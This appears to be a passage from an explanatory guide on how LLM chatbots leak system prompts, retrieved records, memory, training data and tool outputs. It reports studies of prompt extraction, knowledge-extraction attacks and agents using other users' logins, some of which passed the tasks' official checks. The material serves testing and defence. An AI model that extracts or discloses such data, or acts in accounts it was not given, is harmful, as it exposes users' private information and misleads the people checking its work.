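Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers but do not report how many confirmed a leak. Even if all 368 did, and each had one application in the sample, the only evidence for the other 696 of the 1,064 leaks would be agreement between repeats and the judgment of the two reviewers.

Agreement between repeated attempts rules out some invented prompts, because a model that makes up a prompt will often make up a different one next time. Agreement is weaker evidence for generic instructions, which a model could produce each time as a stock answer. For example, if a Kyoto trip planner outputs instructions to act as a friendly guide to Kyoto, keep answers short and avoid political topics in eight of ten attempts, the part about Kyoto is probably right, but the rest could be a stock answer.

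The uncertainty matters most for prompts that consist of common advice, which would do little harm if leaked. It is least of a problem for the most serious leaks, such as keys, because a developer who cancels a key after hearing about it confirms that the key was real.

The main finding would also hold if many of the unconfirmed leaks were false. If the models had invented a quarter of the 696 unconfirmed prompts, 890 of the 1,200 applications, or 74 percent, would still have leaked. About two-thirds would have to be invented for the overall leak rate to fall to 50 percent. The ranking of the platforms is less certain, because the models behind them may differ in how often they invent a consistent prompt.

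Researchers could measure how often the seven-of-ten rule accepts an invented prompt by building a few dozen applications with known prompts on the same platforms and applying the rule to their replies. The same researchers already use known prompts in LeakBench, their benchmark for comparing defences.

Even an accurate count would cover only applications on public platforms. Many of these consist of little more than a prompt, and their developers range from companies to hobbyists. An insurer's application with its own software and guardrails could disclose its system prompt less or more often.

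### Does it matter if a prompt leaks?

People who agree on these numbers still disagree about how much they matter. OWASP argues that the disclosure "does not present the real risk". In its view, the developer's mistake is to put a password in the prompt, or to let a language model enforce a rule about who may see which records. OWASP also considers secrecy of limited use, since people can work out many of a chatbot's restrictions by using it. Similarly, a dentist who files hundreds of claims might guess Larkfield's threshold after noticing that those under $400 are always paid quickly.

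Many developers regard their prompts as intellectual property. Writing a good one can take a lot of trial and error, which a competitor who obtains it can skip. Yang and colleagues agree, and judge that every leaked prompt in their study revealed enough to reconstruct or clone what the application does. They acknowledge that their similarity scores do not measure how useful the leaked text would be to an attacker. Commercial harm is plausible, but the study does not measure it.

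OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, took this argument to court in February 2025, when it sued a rival, Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool and then prompting it to reveal its instructions. OpenEvidence called its system prompt one of its "crown jewels". Pathway responded that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*.

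American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. In a column on the dispute, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely provides can still be trade secrets. If publicly available queries can extract the prompt from most applications, a court might not accept a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to reveal it as a reasonable measure.

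The case against Pathway did not produce an answer. Doximity, which OpenEvidence had also sued, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* calls it perhaps the most closely watched trade secret suit in Massachusetts that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported in November that OpenEvidence had then settled with a third company, Veracity Health, leaving only the Doximity suit.

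Platform operators have a different interest because they store other people's prompts. All six acknowledged the reports from Yang's team. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The study does not give their reasons, but a middle rating seems sensible for a flaw that usually exposes instructions and occasionally a key. The other four assigned no formal rating. OpenAI's public policy excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty program on the grounds that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Many of the developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could obtain their prompts.

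There is also evidence that a leaked prompt can help with a further attack. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf that let an attacker use details from the prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain sensitive configuration files. Supporters of secrecy can point out that the leak made the attack easier. OWASP could reply that the developer needed to fix the tool, and that hiding the prompt would only have delayed an attacker.

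Anthropic publishes the default system prompts of its Claude web and mobile applications and directs readers to them in its *Release Notes*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, the company does this to help developers and the public understand how the models work in practice. Experts broadly welcomed the decision, though they also saw it as a way to gain an edge over competitors such as OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic also publishes earlier versions of these prompts, but not the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

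Publishing its system prompt probably does Anthropic little harm, since a competitor who copies the prompt still does not have the model. A small company that builds a travel planner on someone else's model has more reason to want secrecy, because the prompt may be most of its product, but it cannot count on keeping the prompt secret. Serpa and colleagues cite public collections of system prompts that outsiders extracted from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

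Larkfield could publish its instructions on tone without harm. Its chatbot does not need the $400 threshold to answer members' questions, so the developers can delete it from the prompt. The rule about members' own claims is harmless to disclose once the lookup tool enforces it. Until then, keeping the rule secret would not prevent an accidental leak like the one to Maya.

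## How is leakage from retrieved documents and other users' data tested?

Testers create at least two test users, plant different invented records for each, sign in as one user and look for the other's records. A thorough test checks the replies, the passages the application retrieved and anything it saved for later sessions.

### How a retrieved passage reaches a reply

Before anyone asks a question, the application splits its documents into passages, often called chunks, and stores an embedding for each one. When Maya asks her question, the search finds the passages closest to it. A second model, called a reranker, may then compare these passages with the question more carefully and reorder them, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on retrieval. The application puts the top passages in the prompt, and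 the main model may quote, reword or ignore them.

These steps work the same way whoever is asking, unless the developer adds a check. Splitting a document can also remove signs of whose information it contains. If Larkfield splits a long claim file, the passage with "missed March payment, now on six instalments" may not include Daniel's name.

Information can leak in two ways. The application may retrieve a passage that the signed-in user is not allowed to see, such as Daniel's note in Maya's session. It may also retrieve a permitted passage and disclose more of it than the task needs. Suppose Maya asks the chatbot to draft a letter telling her employer the date of her extraction. The chatbot needs her claim note, which she is allowed to see, but if the letter mentions her blood thinners, it gives her employer health information that the task didn't require. A permission check would keep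 Daniel's note out of Maya's session, but it would not keep the blood thinners out of her letter.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 workplace scenarios that test for both problems. Each fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an assistant may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Human annotators agreed with the task-need labels in 86.5 percent of cases and with the access labels in 80.6 percent, so some of the failures the test counts will be debatable.

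In the study, AI agents passed on inappropriate information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated. This is a problem for an insurer because almost everything in a claim note looks relevant to a claim.

### The permission test

Larkfield could run this test by inventing two members, Ana and Luis, and planting several claim notes with random codes in each member's file. The notes should be similar, such as a claim for a crown in each file, because a search is most likely to mix up similar records.

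The tester signs in as Ana and asks ordinary questions about Ana's crown, then asks about Luis's claim. She saves the retrieved passages and the reply for every question, and checks them for Luis's codes and for reworded versions of his details. She then repeats the test signed in as Luis, checking for Ana's data.

| Luis's note among the passages? | Luis's details in the reply? | Likely meaning |
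|---|---|---|
| No | No | The application passed on this question |
| Yes | No | The search ignores permissions, but the model did not use the note this time |
| Yes | Yes | The note leaked through retrieval |
| No | Yes | The details came by another route, such as the lookup tool, memory or a cache |

The tester also needs to check that Luis can get his own records, because a chatbot could avoid leaks by refusing everyone. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore gives one score for withholding information from unauthorised users and another for providing it to authorised ones.

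The test should cover every route to a record. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes 192 probes of a memory service for AI agents. The service should have denied 164 of them and allowed 28. It could identify each agent, but when an agent requested a record by the record's ID, it checked only which client company the agent belonged to. An agent with low permissions could therefore read a record from another group within the same company. The developers fixed this in May 2026, and none of 36 repeat probes succeeded. Larkfield's lookup tool has a similar fault, since it returns the record for any claim number.

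*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated customers, describes customer-service agents that disclose someone else's account details, typically after accepting an improper change of identity during the conversation. A permission test should include sessions in which Ana's account is signed in but the person typing gives Luis's name. The login should determine which data the chatbot can access, regardless of the name given.

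In *Securing the Agent*, Red Hat engineers Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested retrieval with and without a permission check. They put 300 synthetic documents in a shared system, 100 each for a finance, an engineering and a legal department, and ran 300 probes in which a user from one department searched for another's documents. Without a check, 98 to 100 percent of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage, while none did with a check on retrieval.

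The high figure is unsurprising because each probe asked for the other department's material, which a working search should find. Members asking about their own claims would probably trigger fewer errors. The engineers also tried 90 prompt-injection probes. Without a check, 62 to 80 percent of these retrieved forbidden passages, a smaller share than with the plain questions. A plain question can therefore be enough to get another user's documents from a search that ignores permissions.

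Arceo and Narsing call their measure the cross-tenant leakage rate. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) uses the same name for how often a system discloses one client's information to another. Arceo and Narsing count a probe as a leak as soon as the search returns a forbidden passage, even if the user never sees it, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

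### What a test of replies alone misses

Suppose the search retrieves one of Luis's notes for half of Ana's questions, and the model repeats something from it in 1 of every 100 such cases. A tester who reads the retrieved passages has a 99.9 percent chance of finding the fault within ten questions. A tester who reads only the replies has about a 5 percent chance, because only 0.5 percent of replies leak. The second tester might well report that the chatbot passed, although the note stays out of most replies only because the model usually doesn't repeat it, and a new model or a differently worded question could change that. Even when the reply doesn't leak, the note has already reached the outside company that runs the model.

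A topical rail can't prevent this fault. Ana's question passes the rail because it is about dental claims, and the search retrieves Luis's note for the same reason.

### Memory and summaries

Some applications save information from one session for use in another. To test whether this information leaks between users, the tester mentions a planted fact while signed in as Luis, ends the session, signs in as Ana and asks a related question. The tester also inspects the saved memory, since it may contain Luis's fact even if the answer to Ana's question did not reveal it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes work that traced leaks between users to pooled storage, in which a search for one user returns another user's entries.

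*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that follows planted facts through each stage. Every simulated user has nine pieces of personal data that are always private, plus other facts that may be private for one user but not another, depending on their survey answers. The researchers put the facts in files with neutral names, such as a half-finished loan application called "form.txt", which an agent might open during other work. They measure how often the agent opens a file and check whether a fact then appears in the record passed to the memory-writing software, in the user's own memory, or in another user's memory.

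Summaries make such leaks harder to find. An application might shorten Luis's conversation to "The user is paying for a crown in six instalments." This summary omits the random code, so a search for the code finds nothing. It also omits Luis's name, so if the application retrieves the sentence in Ana's session, the model may treat it as describing her.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested how much such labels matter. In a simulated set of apps, they stored 763 past logins from all 99 users in one shared memory. For 84.7 percent of the apps that the tasks required, the five notes retrieved from memory included another user's login details. The agents rarely used them. An agent running on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the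 current user.

The researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's own. All seven models tested used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether each note named its owner, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1.

So and colleagues conclude that exposure (another user's data reaching the prompt) is a poor measure of harm. Their results support this for logins, which do damage only when an agent uses them. The gap between exposure and harm may be smaller for claim notes, because a model can leak one by mentioning it. Larkfield should record exposure and disclosure separately, and treat any exposure as a fault to fix.

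The stress test was deliberately severe, so its rates do not show how often agents misuse accounts in practice. But the missing login was plausible, because for 79.5 percent of the required apps, every note retrieved from the shared memory belonged to someone else. In 29 runs, an agent passed the task's official check while using another person's account, so testers can't rely on task success to rule out misuse.

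Gupta and colleagues found that memory helped agents leave out information a task did not need, but also let more information reach the wrong users. A company that tested only for unneeded information could therefore conclude that memory had improved privacy.

Saved facts can also reveal more together than apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive connection appears only when an agent combines records from several sessions. For example, one Larkfield session might mention a member's weekly appointments and another the address of an addiction clinic. The test gives the agent an ordinary task that does not require the connection and checks whether the answer states it anyway. If it doesn't, the test also checks whether the agent received the facts. An agent that received both facts but did not connect them might do so in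 its next answer.

### Shared caches

A cache stores recently used data so that an application doesn't have to fetch it again. If Larkfield cached replies by question alone, Maya could ask "What do I still owe?" and receive Daniel's answer.

In March 2023, a caching bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of another user's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to an open-source library for Redis, which OpenAI used to cache user information. OpenAI also found that the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug*.

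A tester who checked permissions by reading only the chatbot's replies would have missed the titles, which appeared in the list of past chats. OpenAI also said that the first message of a new conversation might have appeared in another person's history if both users were active around the same time, so a tester who used one account after the other could have missed that too. Testers should also use both accounts at once and check everything on the screen.

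*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, summarises published guidance on these risks. OWASP warns against carelessly storing data with different access rules in one shared index, and Amazon recommends separate indexes or filters for each client company. The review adds that every request should carry a token identifying the client, and that the model, the search and the cache should each check it before providing data. Larkfield would need the same checks for each member. A tester can use this list of components to make sure each one is tested.

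### Counting what leaked

Researchers commonly report three measures of a retrieval leak. The first is the number of distinct passages disclosed, so a note that appears in five replies counts once. The second is the number of disclosed items of personal data, such as a diagnosis or a missed payment. The third is the share of queries whose replies disclose anything protected.

Suppose Larkfield plants ten notes for Luis, each with three personal details. The tester signs in as Ana and asks 20 questions, and the application retrieves three passages for each. Four replies contain something from Luis's notes:

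| Question | Notes disclosed | Details disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Two from note 1, one from note 2 |
| 9 | 1 | One repeated from question 4, one new |
| 13 | 5 | One |
| 17 | 2 | One, repeated from question 4 |

Without the repeats, the replies disclosed three notes and five details:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct passages disclosed | 3 of 10 planted notes | 30% |
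| Personal data items disclosed | 5 of 30 planted details | 17% |
| Queries that disclosed anything | 4 of 20 questions | 20% |

Published studies may use a different denominator. *LeakDojo* (2026), which studies attacks on retrieval systems, divides the number of distinct passages retrieved by the largest number the queries could have retrieved, which in Larkfield's case is 20 × 3 = 60. If Larkfield divided the three disclosed notes by 60 instead of 10, its result would be 5 percent instead of 30 percent.

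*LeakDojo* counts a query as a leak only if the reply repeats, in order, more than half of the words in at least one retrieved passage (ROUGE-L recall above 0.5). Question 13 disclosed one detail, so it would probably not count.

### The February 2026 benchmark

In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for extracting as much text as possible from a retrieval system. They used four collections: medical conversations, Enron emails, text about Harry Potter and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. They tested three embedding models and four chat models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All four chat models have newer successors.

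Five of the six attacks tested combined text meant to steer the search with an explicit request to copy whatever it found, and the sixth used ordinary-looking questions. Each attack used 200 queries, and the system retrieved up to three passages per query, for a maximum of 600 passages per attack.

The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately, then together. The retrieval score is the number of distinct target passages retrieved divided by the total number of passages retrieved, including repeats. The generation score measures how similar the replies are to those passages, in wording or in meaning. The combined score is like the retrieval score but counts only passages that the replies also reproduced closely enough. The attack success rate is the share of queries that retrieved a target passage and received a reply that an LLM judged informative.

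The researchers compared four defences with no defence, and the table shows the results for the medical conversations. The first column of numbers gives the highest combined score among the five attacks that requested copies.

| Defence | Requests for copies: highest combined score | Ordinary-looking questions: combined score | Ordinary-looking questions: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 8.8% | 100% |
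| System prompt tells the model not to reveal private text | 42.7% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Model must summarise the passages | 12.8% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| Search drops passages that match the query poorly | 16.2% | 4.0% | 98.5% |
| An LLM rejects suspicious queries | 0% | 9.2% | 100% |

With no defence, the strongest attack obtained about 349 distinct passages in 200 queries. The ordinary-looking questions retrieved 276 distinct passages, but the replies closely reproduced only about 53. These replies mostly reworded the text, sharing about 11 percent of its wording, compared with over 99 percent for the other attacks. Reworded text can still reveal private details such as a diagnosis, so the questions may have leaked many of them despite the low combined score.

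The success rate has the opposite problem, because this benchmark would count a customer's normal question as a successful attack if the chatbot gave a useful answer from the documents. A rate of 100 percent therefore shows that the chatbot answered the questions, but is little evidence that it disclosed anything improper.

The LLM filter that rejected suspicious queries stopped all five attacks that requested copies, on all four collections. Those attacks were easy to recognise because they used the same kind of explicit instruction. The filter rejected none of the ordinary-looking questions about medicine, yet their retrieval score rose from 46 percent with no defence to 52 percent with the filter. The filter can't have caused that increase, so differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may also be chance.

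The instruction not to reveal private text worked much better on some collections than on others. Against the attack that worked best on the undefended system, it cut the combined score from 87 to 31 percent for the Enron emails, but only from 62 to 57 percent for Harry Potter, and it made no difference for Pokémon. The models may have withheld text mainly when it looked personal. If so, a similar instruction at Larkfield might protect claim notes better than it would protect the internal claims handbook.

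Dropping poorly matching passages is effective against queries that have little to do with the documents. A strict enough cutoff reduced retrieval scores to nearly zero for almost every attack, but it also made the system much worse at finding documents for legitimate questions. A cutoff would be a poor defence against mix-ups between members, because Luis's note about a crown closely matches Ana's question about one.

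The benchmark has no user accounts or access rules, so it cannot test whether a system gives one person's record to another. Larkfield would need a permission test to detect Daniel's note appearing in Maya's session. Once it has a working permission check, the benchmark's methods could help it measure how much a single member can copy of the material they are permitted to see.

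## Can a chatbot reveal data its model was trained on?

A chatbot can reveal training data because models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them later. The danger is greatest when a company trains a model on its own support transcripts or internal files. It is less clear how often finished chatbots do this, because many published tests use small or older models.

### What a model memorises

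Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, but it also learns some passages word for word. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early demonstration in which the researchers added one sentence with a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Given the start of the sentence and a few digits, the model completed the number. The model was too small to have stored the whole collection, and the researchers stopped training before it got worse at predicting new text, so excessive training does not explain the result.

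Suppose Larkfield fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on several thousand old support transcripts so that the chatbot sounds like its staff. Companies often run such a small collection through training several times, so the model would be trained on Daniel's payment plan repeatedly. Deleting his transcript afterwards would not remove the plan from the model, because training would already have changed the model's parameters. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), chat models rarely repeat training data under standard tests, but fine-tuning can also make them reproduce passages they memorised earlier.

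In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. The models learned to write follow-up plans, so people's names appeared in their input but not in the text they learned to write. The researchers then gave each model extracts from the records and counted how many different names from the collection appeared in its output.

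| Model | Names before fine-tuning | Names after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 719 | 1,334 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 558 | 1,236 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,002 | 310 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,090 | 1,174 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 883 | 301 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 671 | 770 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,528 | 4,626 |

The hospital's records are private, so the original models had presumably never seen them. Those models probably guessed common German names or copied names from the extracts. A company that tested only the fine-tuned model would count such guesses as memorised data. Fine-tuning raised the number of names in five cases and lowered it in two.

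A name on its own also reveals little. When the researchers counted only correct names in the correct place in a record, no fine-tuned model produced more than 40, while the original Gemma 3 12B produced 51. The counts rose for some models when the extract included the name's first letter. For Larkfield, the serious failure would be revealing Daniel's name together with his missed payment, which a count of names does not measure.

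### Revealing that a record was in the training set

A model can leak information about a person without repeating anything they wrote. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text that was not in it. A membership test uses this difference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training set.

The harm depends on what the people in the training set have in common. If Larkfield fine-tuned a model only on transcripts from members who had fallen behind on payments, anyone who could show that Daniel's transcript was among them would learn that he had fallen behind. If the transcripts came from all members, the same test would reveal only that he was a member.

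Someone running a membership test already has the record, or a good guess at it, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it, while someone attempting extraction wants the record's contents. Membership tests also work best with the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which Larkfield's developers may be able to see but its members cannot.

Outsiders cannot check either kind of result for most commercial models because they do not know what was in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) avoids this problem by fine-tuning two small models on Enron emails, with each target record repeated a set number of times. Planting invented secrets in the training data also solves the problem, without requiring real people's data.

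### The planted-secret test

Carlini and colleagues proposed a test that a developer can run before releasing a model. The developer picks a sentence with a gap, fills the gap with a random value and adds the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times. After training, the developer ranks every value that could have filled the gap by how likely the model finds it. The planted value's rank gives a score called exposure:

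exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

For example, a four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the planted code ranks tenth, its exposure is log₂(10,000) − log₂(10), or about 10 bits.

| Rank of the planted code among 10,000 | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 (the maximum) |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the code when guessing in the model's order. A code that the model has not learned should have an exposure of around 1, since it is as likely to rank in the top half as in the bottom half. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets. An exposure of 10 is close to the maximum for a four-digit code but far below the maximum of about 30 for a nine-digit number.

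Exposure measures how highly a model ranks a secret among the possible alternatives, not the probability that a chatbot will reveal it. In one of the researchers' experiments, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion possibilities. But the number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so always choosing the most likely digit would not have produced the number. The score is useful mainly because it can detect weak memorisation before any reply contains the secret.

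Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' emails. Phrases planted once among a billion sequences showed no sign of memorisation. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for the researchers' extraction methods to recover it. A much smaller translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, fully memorised a phrase planted four times. A company's transcripts are closer in size to the translation model's training data, though both models predate today's chatbots.

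### Later refinements

Researchers still use exposure, but they now report it alongside other measures. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to four-digit codes in fine-tuning data and separately checked whether the model wrote the code. They also tested models with the code hidden, supplied or replaced by a different one. If a model writes the replacement code, it is copying from its input rather than recalling its training.

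Their results show that a low reading from one test design can be misleading. In one experiment, codes that appeared twice had an exposure well above the baseline when the training data also contained other codes repeated up to 64 times, but exposure fell to the baseline when every planted code appeared only twice. A code that appeared a few times late in training could also leave a stronger trace than one that appeared much more often earlier.

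Memorisation depended most on whether the code appeared in the model's input during training. When it did, the model learned to copy the code and barely memorised it, even after many repetitions. A few repetitions could be enough for strong memorisation when the code appeared only in the answer the model had to produce.

This suggests that Larkfield's most dangerous transcripts are those in which staff give details that can't be predicted from earlier in the conversation. If a staff member looks up a payment plan in the database and describes it in the reply, the model can get better at predicting those details only by memorising them. If the staff member repeats a claim number that the member typed, the model can learn to copy it from the earlier message. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test support transcripts, but Larkfield could do so by planting some codes that staff repeat from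 a member's message and others that first appear in the staff reply.

Szep and colleagues also found that repetition in the training data was a poor predictor of leakage. In one of their fine-tuned models, the number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model produced it. So a company cannot assume a detail is safe because it occurs only once or twice.

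Counterfactual memorisation compares a model's predictions with and without a given record in the training data. This gives good evidence that the record itself caused any difference, but it requires training more than one model. Another measure is based on the shortest prompt that produces a given passage.

### Do longer conversations disclose more?

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested whether models disclose more training data over a conversation than in a single reply. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, three older models trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails. They could therefore check replies against 168,202 real email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers.

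Each conversation had ten scripted messages. In some conversations, the model also received two retrieved Wikipedia passages with each message, and none of these passages contained any of the contact details. The researchers either kept the earlier messages and replies in the model's input or cleared them each time. They ran 200 conversations under each set of conditions and repeated the main experiments three times.

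A detail counted only if it matched exactly and was not already in the model's input. The second condition matters because the testers' messages contained some real addresses. In the main experiment, it excluded between 29 and 53 percent of the matches, depending on the model. The table shows the average number of different details disclosed per conversation.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, history kept | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, history kept |
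|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

With retrieval, keeping the history raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9, but the length of the history made little difference. Keeping only the previous message and reply led to at least as much disclosure, on average, as keeping the whole conversation. Without retrieval, the effect of history was inconsistent, and for Pythia-12B the disclosure count was lower when the history was kept.

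Retrieval reduced disclosure in all three models. When the history was cleared, random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced at least 91 percent of the reduction, so the relevance of the retrieved passages explains little of it. Unrelated text may steer the model away from writing emails, and even one earlier exchange may steer it back.

Some of the details counted as disclosures could be guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a last name and the company's domain. Khaderi and colleagues therefore removed every address that a model could have built from words in its input or reply. Keeping the history still raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4 with retrieval. Phone numbers also matched real ones more often than guessing would explain.

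An outsider would have had trouble using the results, because only 18 to 28 percent of the new email addresses the models wrote were in the Enron collection, and nothing in the replies showed which ones. The models also had no chat training, so these counts do not predict how much Larkfield's chatbot would disclose. These results are a reason to test whole conversations with the live application's history setting. Clearing the history would be an awkward fix, because the chatbot could no longer understand a follow-up such as "When is that due?"

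### Why blocking exact copies is not enough

Larkfield could compare each reply with its training transcripts and block any long run of matching words. This would catch direct copies, but a model that has memorised a passage usually gives near-copies a high probability too. When Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a model's training data, the model ranked it first. The next two numbers, 281265117 and 281265011, each differed from it by one digit, and the rest of the researchers' list were also close variants. A filter that blocked only the planted number would let all the variants through.

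A phone number with a wrong digit may be useless, but a paraphrase can reveal everything that matters, as with the $400 rule. A small change of format, such as the dashes Claude Haiku 4.5 added to a phone number in SSP-Bench, can also get past a filter for exact copies. That number came from the model's input rather than its training data, but a filter on the reply would have the same difficulty with either. Some developers now look for altered copies in their own tests. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, evaluations of Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 measured both approximate and exact recovery of training passages. Khaderi and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their figures may miss some disclosures.

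### When can a company call a model anonymous?

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that trains a model on personal data has a reason to show that the finished model is anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out how to judge such claims.

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For every person whose data went into training, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to give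 out personal data from its training set cannot be anonymous.

Larkfield's guardrails would help meet only part of this standard. An output filter can make it harder to obtain data through the chat window, but it does not stop someone who has a copy of the model. The EDPB also recognises that the model's parameters may retain personal data in a different form from the original text, so blocking exact copies would not be enough.

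Extraction tests count as evidence, but passing a test against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Regulators look at how many tests the company ran, how often and how well, and may expect more for a public model than for one that only employees can use. The company should record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from the evidence that the company's measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

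A planted-secret test can therefore undermine a claim of anonymity more easily than it can establish one. If Larkfield's model reveals a planted code, real details in similar transcripts are probably at risk too. But a test that recovers no codes is only weak evidence that a real member's details are safe if they appeared later in training or in a different part of a transcript.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft adopted on July 7, 2026, explain in more detail what counts as a successful extraction. A method can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but its result must be reliable enough to tell that person apart from others. In one example, someone makes many guesses and gets one employee's salary right, but this does not count as a success because they cannot tell which guess is correct. The Enron results raise a similar question because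 most of the addresses the models wrote did not match real ones, though a real address might still be easy to confirm elsewhere.

The draft also suggests comparing what someone can infer about a person with and without that person's record in the original data. This comparison is close to counterfactual memorisation, so researchers already have a way to measure the difference. The EDPB advises companies to repeat their assessments over time and expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper.

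According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final guidelines will replace the 2014 guidance on which the 2024 opinion relies. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. For example, an independent research institute might be unable to identify anyone from a model, while Larkfield could match the model's output to the claims database. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026.

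A second draft from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers models trained on data collected from the internet. It warns that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If developers unintentionally collect sensitive data, such as health information, it calls for extraction testing, output filters and continued monitoring. The guidelines do not cover a company's own records, so they would not apply to Larkfield's transcripts, but the GDPR still could.

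## How does information leave through tools, links and logs?

Private information can leak through tools, links and logs when an application sends it somewhere other than the chat window, such as an email tool, a website, a log file or the outside company that runs the model. The reply may contain nothing private, so a tester who reads only replies can miss the leak.

### Ways out of Larkfield's chatbot

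Suppose Larkfield extends its chatbot to send emails for members, search for specialists in a directory that another company runs, and display links and pictures in its chat window.

Maya asks the chatbot to tell her employer the date of her tooth extraction. When the chatbot only drafted letters, she could read the draft and delete the line about her blood thinners. Now the model writes the recipient and the text as arguments of a tool call, and the application sends the email without showing it to her. Maya sees only the reply "I've let your employer know." The moderation rail checks that reply but not the email.

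The directory can receive private information too. The model only needs to search for "oral surgeon" and a postcode. If it searches for "oral surgeon, patient on blood thinners, behind on payments", the directory company learns about the patient's medication and late payments, and may store both with the search.

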